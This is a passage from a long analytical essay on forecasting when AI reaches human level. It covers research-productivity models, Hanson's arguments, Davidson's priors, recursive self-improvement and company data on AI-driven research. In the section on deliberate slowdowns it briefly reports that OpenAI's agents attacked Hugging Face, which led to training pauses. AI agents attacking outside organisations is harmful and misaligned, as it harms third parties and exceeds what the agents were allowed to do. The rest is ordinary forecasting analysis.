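He thinks the first two adjustments together slow AI by about a factor of two, which would at least cancel the third. He wanted to show that the age of em would last long enough to be worth studying. Ems would run so fast that they could experience a career of a century or more within one economic doubling. Ten months would therefore feel to them like at least a thousand years.

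The argument is weak where it assumes that AI advances at the same rate as everything else. At 24 years per doubling, the world economy completed a little over half a doubling from 2012 to 2026. By Hanson's count, AI should have covered about 5% of the remaining distance in that time. Language processing has clearly covered far more, without a matching speedup in the rest of the economy. Economic growth may determine the average rate of innovation, but it's a poor guide to progress in a field that attracts a rapidly growing share of the world's money and talent.

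### How research effort turns into progress

Economists relate progress to research effort with idea-production equations. Davidson's model of research is one, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a more general version:

growth rate of A = δ · I^λ · A^(−β)

Here I is research effort, A is again the level of technology, and δ is again a constant. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress becomes when more people do research at the same time. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if λ is ½, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they used to after A doubles.

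The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate the effective number of researchers, then compared it with the growth those researchers produced. In computer chips, one of their cases, research effort rose more than 18-fold. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while the growth produced per researcher fell 41-fold, so growth fell to a little over half its earlier level. With growth per researcher falling at that rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep productivity growing at a constant pace.

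Such figures are consistent with research still producing progress. A forecast depends on how much technology improves each time research effort doubles, and that varies enormously between fields.

| What improved | What went into it | Doublings of the result per doubling of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density since the early 1970s | Researchers | About 5 |
| Efficiency of image recognition over 7 years | Total researcher-years in AI | 5.5 |
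| Efficiency of AI algorithms | Computing power for experiments | 0.95 |
| Productivity of the American economy | Researchers | 0.32 |

The chip figure comes from density doubling about 21 times in 43 years while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. The bottom row follows from Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations with Bloom and colleagues' data. It means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%.

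Davidson based the figure for image recognition on an analysis by OpenAI. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, by a factor of 44 in seven years. The algorithms' efficiency therefore doubled about 5.5 times, while AI's total researcher-years doubled about once if they grew by 11% a year. Davidson notes that the figure may understate what researchers contribute, because it leaves out advances such as new kinds of model.

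Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used the value of 0.95 in their model of computing slowdowns. It is much lower than 5.5 mainly because its input is computing power instead of researchers. Computing power that grows 3.3-fold a year doubles about 12 times in seven years, so crediting the ImageNet gains to it would lower the 5.5 to about 0.46. Because both inputs grew together, we can't determine from these figures how much each contributed. A forecaster who credits researchers will expect a hiring boom to matter a great deal, while one who credits computing power will expect it to hardly matter.

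Researchers also disagree about what falling research productivity means. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares science to a car that slows down, which could be due to a rougher road or a failing engine. The speedometer reading would be the same in both cases. Growth per researcher might similarly fall because the easy ideas are gone, or because funding and institutions have got worse. The chip estimate, for example, depends heavily on Intel's spending, so part of the decline may reflect one company's problems. A young field like AI could escape the decline if the cause is institutional and its own institutions are different, but it would probably face the same decline eventually if the cause is a shortage of easy ideas.

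### Hanson's square root

Hanson believes that useful progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many people would make progress only twice as fast. He says that people have measured this relationship in some cases. He also argues that if progress were proportional to the number of formal researchers, every society would be vastly underinvesting in them, because they are a tiny part of the workforce. Countries that spend more on formal research would also grow much faster, but he says that studies find little relation between research spending and growth.

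Neither argument is very strong. Many economists do think societies underinvest in research, because inventors keep only a small part of the benefit. Comparing countries can't settle the matter, since a country that does little research can use discoveries made elsewhere. Research could greatly affect the world's growth while hardly affecting which countries grow fastest. His more general point, that most innovation happens outside formal research, is plausible for the economy but less so for AI, where a few laboratories produce many of the largest advances.

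He was answering people who think ordinary AI would follow ems almost immediately. They imagine a million em researchers, each a hundred times as good as an average one and running a million times as fast. That is a hundred billion times the effort of the thousand or so AI researchers working at any time in the past. If progress is proportional to effort, three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

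Square-root returns don't refute this, because the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that speedup three centuries of progress would take a little over eight hours. Hanson's argument about cost is a much better objection. An em that runs a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so a million of them would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed. The em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for such a team. Hanson adds that the same spending could speed up many other fields, and that researchers with outstanding records were partly lucky, so copies of them would do less well on new problems.

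### What returns do to the forecast

How progress depends on effort matters more when effort grows at an ordinary rate. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in twenty years while its research effort grew by 5% a year. As calculated at the start, the rest takes 51 years if progress is proportional to effort and 380 years if each doubling of effort brings the same progress. If progress instead grows with the square root of effort, its speed rises by 2.5% a year and the rest takes about 85 years.

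The table adds two other futures for the same field.

| Returns to effort | Effort keeps growing at 5% | Effort stops growing | Effort rises tenfold now, then stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 51 years | 240 years | 24 years |
| Square root | 85 years | 300 years | 95 years |
| Steady per doubling | 380 years | Never | Never |

In the bottom row, a sudden tenfold increase takes the field from 5% to about 17%, where it stops. This is a simplification, since a larger workforce would need time to make those gains, but it shows why λ and β have such different effects. Crowding among researchers (a low λ) makes each increase in effort less useful, but the field still moves faster. When ideas keep getting harder to find, the benefit of a one-off increase fades, and progress continues only if effort keeps growing.

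AI research has probably grown faster than 5% a year. Davidson cites the AI Index, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over the two decades before 2019. If effort grew at that rate during the twenty years in which a field covered 5% of the distance, and continued to grow at the same rate, the remaining 95% would take 27 more years with proportional returns and 48 with square-root returns.

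Hanson's survey offers a rough check. Growth of 11.4% a year would have made AI progress almost nine times as fast by the end of the twenty years with proportional returns, and about three times as fast with square-root returns. Researchers would surely have noticed a ninefold increase, yet five of the nine who answered Hanson's question about speed saw no acceleration. Whatever scale they had in mind, their answers fit steady progress per doubling better than proportional returns. However, their own subfields may have grown much less than AI as a whole, and papers are an imperfect measure of effort.

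### Forecasting from inputs alone

In his report on semi-informative priors, Davidson estimates the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 without using the fraction of the distance already covered. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then asks what probability this person should have given in 2021.

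The simplest version, as Epoch AI explains, treats every calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 years without success, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's standard rule for such cases gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance over the sixteen years to 2036. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for AGI.

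Davidson therefore chooses a lower starting chance. He looks at other ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields have tried to build, and at inventions that transformed work and society, and settles on 1 in 300 for the first year. With his preferred settings, the chance in the next year after n failures is 1/(300 + n):

1. After 64 failures, the chance in the next year is 1/364.
2. The chance of failing sixteen more times is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except 363/379, or 95.8%.
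3. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

He then replaces years with his 1% steps in total researcher-years or in the computing power of the largest training run. The table shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The last column assumes that the starting chance is high and that serious attempts began only in 2000.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
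|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central answer doubles when researcher-years are used instead of calendar years, because AI research has grown unusually fast. American research in general grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, which gives about four trials a year. AI research grew by 11% a year, which gives more than ten. If it had grown by only 3% a year, the answer would have been 3.2%, slightly below the answer for calendar years. If it had grown by 21% a year, the answer would have been 11%.

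Computing power gives the highest central answer because the price of computing and spending on it were both changing quickly. Davidson assumed that the price would fall 100-fold between 2020 and 2036. He considered two costs for the largest training run in 2036, $100 million and $100 billion, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3. At the lower cost, the run would use about 2,200 times as much computing power as GPT-3 did. Developers had already passed 300 times GPT-3's computing power by about 2025, so his cautious case now looks too low.

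Combining the three versions, with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His plausible range for 2036 is 1 to 18%. The choice of input changes the central answer by a factor of less than four, far less than the ratio of 380 years to 51. One reason is that he partly bases the starting chances for researchers and computing power on the one for calendar years.

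In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), Hanson complained about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. He also thought such a simple model was better for estimating a median date than the chance of an unusually early one. That is a serious criticism, because the chance of AGI by 2036 is that kind of estimate. Two other reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, thought the inputs were too vague to justify such a precise answer.

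When Davidson divided AGI into 100 independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first century the same, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%. Having many requirements makes success in the first few decades less likely, which moves some of the probability to later years. This result need not conflict with the argument that many small steps make early success almost impossible, because Davidson assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020, whereas Hanson assumes that most of the steps are still missing.

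The fraction covered would supply the missing information. Someone who trusts an estimate that AI covered 5% of the distance in twenty years should give AGI by 2036 a much lower chance than Davidson does, and someone who thinks AI had already covered more than half should give it a higher one. His framework is most useful to people who don't trust any such estimate. It also shows that the failure to build AGI since 1956 is weak evidence against building it soon, unless one already expected the work to take many centuries.

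### If the population falls

All of these forecasts would move later if research inputs shrank. Hanson expects that to happen once the world's population peaks in about thirty years, and he argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that innovation would then slow to a stop.

He reasons that people take the easiest improvements first, which makes later ones harder, but a richer world with better tools can pursue more ideas. Growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, so the two effects seem to balance, and each year brings about the same number of improvements of about the same relative size. If the economy then shrinks to half its peak, people should find at most half as many improvements a year. A smaller economy also loses economies of scale, and fewer workers have to support more retired people.

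Hanson points to a model by the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors, in which technology improves at a rate that depends on population and existing technology. If population falls exponentially, so does the growth rate of technology, and consumption per person settles at a fixed level instead of rising forever.

Hanson's claim makes sense for total future innovation, which is limited in a steadily shrinking economy if innovation depends on total output. An economy that halves every 60 years will produce, over its infinite future, only as much as it would in 87 years at its peak output. A reader objected that a smaller economy would merely innovate more slowly. That is right about any particular year, since the rate never reaches zero.

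Hanson converts that limit into years of ordinary growth. Suppose the economy doubles every D years until the peak and then halves every H years. After the peak, the shrinking economy's total future output is H/ln 2 times its peak yearly output. An economy that kept growing would produce D(2^(T/D) − 1)/ln 2 times that yearly output in T years. Setting the two equal gives:

T = D · log₂(1 + H/D)

With D at 23.9 years and H at 60, T is 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation. The next table shows his three cases and the smallest fraction of the distance a field must have covered in the past twenty years to reach human level within each limit.

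| Children per woman | Years for population to halve | Years' worth of innovation left | Fraction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 58 | 26% |
| 1.48 | 60 | 73 | 21% |
| 1.68 | 120 | 92 | 18% |

A typical answer of 5% in Hanson's survey falls far short, since at that speed a field would have covered only about 23% of the distance after 73 years' worth of innovation. Among the respondents whose subfields still had some way to go, only Cardie, who answered 20% for language processing, gave a figure high enough for even the most generous case.

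The wait after that could be long. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson describes a decline of several centuries that would end only when insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, had become numerous enough for the world's population to grow again. He expects such groups to lose little by resisting new technology if hardly any is appearing.

The date of the world population peak is uncertain. The United Nations' central projection in 2024 put it in the mid-2080s, about thirty years later than Hanson's guess. Using that date would raise the middle case from 73 years' worth of innovation to about 103 and lower the required fraction to 16%. Hanson accepts that the peak could come later than he assumed, but doubts that better estimates would give more than a century's worth of innovation.

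One reader objected that innovation per year of human life matters more than innovation per calendar year, so slower progress does no harm if fewer people live through each stage of technology. That may be a good reason to worry less about a pause, but it doesn't bring human-level AI any sooner. Another reader thought that innovation had historically caused population growth more than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth of the people. Jones doubts that fewer but better-educated people could make up for a shrinking population, and told the Stanford Graduate School of Business, "Basically, the answer's no." However, he was talking about a population shrinking toward zero, whereas in Hanson's middle case it only halves in the first sixty years after the peak.

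A more direct problem for the forecast is that AI research need not shrink with the population. AI researchers are a very small share of the world's workers, and that share can grow for decades. A workforce that halves every 60 years shrinks by about 1.1% a year. If AI researchers' share of it grows by 5% a year, their number still grows by almost 4%. Their number would eventually fall too, since no field can employ everyone, but probably much too late to matter for a forecast of this century.

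Human-level AI would also remove the link between population and innovation. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a society wanting more research could manufacture machines to do people's work, though it can't manufacture more people. More output would then pay for more machine workers, which would produce more output and ideas. They estimate about an even chance that, before 2100, widespread automation will occur and be followed by growth about ten times as fast as today's. They consider regulation one of the likelier things to prevent this. Hanson makes the same exception to his forecast, saying that growth could continue if human-level AI became cheap enough before the economy had shrunk too far.

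## Research done by AI systems

Hiring more researchers can speed up AI progress. When AI systems do the research, progress can speed up even without more hiring, because each better system helps people build the next one sooner. The field's speed over the remaining distance then depends partly on how much distance it has already covered.

If the first 10% of the distance took 20 years, the other 90% will take 180 more at constant speed. If the speed instead doubles with each further 10 percentage points, the next 10 points take ten years, the 10 after that take five, and the last 10 take about two weeks. The remaining time is then 20 × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512), or just under 20 years.

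But research may also get harder. If each 10 points takes twice as much work as the 10 before, the two effects cancel, so every step takes twenty years and the total is again 180 years.

| Work for each 10 points, compared with the 10 before | Years for the remaining 90% |
|---|---|
| The same | 20 |
| 1.5 times as much | 55 |
| Twice as much | 180 |
| Three times as much | 2,250 |

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this comparison between the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research. In its simplest version, more productive researchers speed up progress without affecting whether it is self-reinforcing. For example, if the two effects cancel, doubling researchers' productivity cuts the wait from 180 years to 90, but each step still takes as long as the one before. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of a self-reinforcing loop, and such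 a loop can begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

The example also ignores the time needed to train and test each new system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't run away to infinity unless the time for each cycle of improvement rapidly approaches zero. If no step could take less than a year, the remaining 90% would take about 24 years instead of 20. Nearly all of the extra time would fall in the last 50 percentage points, which would take five years instead of a little over one.

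### What the companies have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where people have none. At AL4, Claude "leads" a task, meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

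At the level below, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk. Nearly two-thirds of the work was just below the "leads" level, so reading "most of a task" slightly more generously could raise the 26% considerably.

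In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a minimum success rate. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

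OpenAI also found that by mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked less than the people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. This may be compatible with METR's review of the company in autumn 2026, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI supplied 80% of a doubling in speed, AI alone raised the speed to about 1.8 times its earlier level,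 just short of twofold. METR's finding depends, however, on Anthropic's private measure of capability and on data that outsiders can't check.

### Why the share can rise faster than the speed

In a 100-day project, researchers might spend 60 days working and 40 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI halves the working time, the project takes 70 days and research goes about 1.4 times as fast. If AI does all the work instantly, the project still takes 40 days, so research goes only 2.5 times as fast.

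This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI eliminates a share s of the total time, the speed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, research would go only 35% faster. Anthropic has run into this limit with programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

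OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says overall progress will probably be slower than the growth in its measures of agent use. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents produced in August.

However, the same law implies that research accelerates sharply as AI takes over the last of the work. Eliminating half of the time research takes makes it twice as fast, eliminating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and 99% a hundred times. A small speedup today is therefore weak evidence that the speedup will stay small once AI can do nearly everything.

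Agents may also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Agents at OpenAI's research organisation work 3.1 days for each human day, which is about three-quarters of all working time there. If an agent-day were worth a tenth of a human day, agents would add only 31% to human output.

AI might also make the easy improvements and leave the hard ones to people. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it may pick many apples in the first hour and hardly any after that.

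METR tested something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on a version that people had already improved many times, and the models made only small contributions. By METR's estimate, which it calls very uncertain, people would have achieved a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

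### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how strong the feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Their calculation has three parts:

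1. **The return to research.** The efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year, and research effort roughly triples too. Efficiency therefore grows by about 1% for each 1% of growth in research effort, a return of 1.
2. **The gain in ability.** If algorithms become 1% more efficient, the ECI score rises by about 0.065 points. Doubling their efficiency raises it by about 4.5 points.
3. **The gain in research effort.** This is the increase in effective research effort that each ECI point brings. Nobody has measured it well, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

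The feedback sustains itself if

return to research × 6.5 × gain in research effort per ECI point > 1

With a return of 1, each point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In 2026 Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough. The gain would have had to be almost twelvefold to reach 15% per point.

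A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, each improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement about 0.56 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement. If the feedback stayed at that strength and outside inputs kept growing, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without it.

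The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2 to 4% per point. Faster staff also don't increase total research effort in proportion, since research needs experiments as well as labour.

But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold varies a lot depending on which one is used. In every case, the table assumes that research effort triples each year.

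| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but algorithms aren't improving that fast, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

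The 9% is also an average over about a year and a half, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If all of the fourfold improvement in productivity came during the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain per point during that stretch was above the 15% threshold. So the calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average over the year and a half, but much weaker evidence about the present.

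Even a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI might not bring it to human level at everything. AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as in making a program run faster. If a program spends half its time on each of two steps and AI makes one instantaneous, the program runs only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. They also think AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving equally at other work. Some subfields would then reach human level very quickly while others stayed far behind, so the date for AI as a whole would depend on how many subfields have to reach it.

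### Forecasts of a rapid acceleration

Naam thinks AI is still a long way from automating research. He estimates that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's research tasks is 16 minutes. A working week is 150 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about seven more times for agents to handle week-long tasks as reliably.

He also argues that each gain in ability will speed up research by less than the last, while requiring more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude from their model that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In September, according to Noahpinion, Naam wrote that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's review of Anthropic has made that claim harder to defend, although one company's private data can't establish whether progress is accelerating across the whole field.

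Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that its author had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but came to expect it to be faster, partly because AI had become more useful for research. On large programming tasks with easily checked results, the 50% time horizon seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Naam's estimate for real research tasks is 33 times shorter than METR's. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of AI research has easily checked results.

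The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years by persistently trying many approaches. The comparison works well for tasks such as speeding up code, but less well for research that needs large training runs. A computer needs little time or computing power to check a finished proof, but testing an idea about training may take weeks and a lot of computing power.

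The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the speed AI adds to coding doubles every 3.5 to 5 months. It associates a 20-fold speed with AI that can take over all of a company's coding. Going from the fourfold speed that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 to 20-fold would raise the added speed from 3 to 19 times the original speed. At the estimated rate, that would take nine to thirteen months, which gives a date between January and May 2027.

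Both the starting point and the trend rely on employees' self-reports. Coding is also only part of research. If coding takes half of researchers' time, making it 20 times as fast speeds up research by a factor of about 1.9.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarises a 2023 estimate by Davidson, who measured progress by the share of human cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. His median estimate for going from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years, with an 80% chance that it would take between 0.8 and 12.5 years. At a constant rate, the last 80% would take four times as long as the first 20%, so his median implies a large acceleration unless AI reaches 20% in under nine months.

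Other forecasts are divided. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, how likely it was that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

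### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers may also choose to slow down. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It paused training again in September.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for regulation, but that President Trump rejected new rules.

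Pausing one model doesn't necessarily slow research overall. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early tests suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. But researchers shifted computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

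Short pauses in research have little effect on when human-level AI arrives. If all research stops for two weeks and then continues as before, human-level AI arrives two weeks later than it otherwise would. The delay is shorter if companies keep building data centres during the pause and can use them afterwards.

A lasting limit on speed causes a far longer delay than a short pause, because it stops the feedback from building up. In the example at the start of this section, the remaining 90% took 20 years when the speed doubled with every 10 points. If developers agreed never to go faster than four times the original speed, the next 10 points would take ten years and each 10 after that would take five, for a total of 50 years. If they instead stopped all research for one year and then resumed the old pattern, the total would be 21 years.
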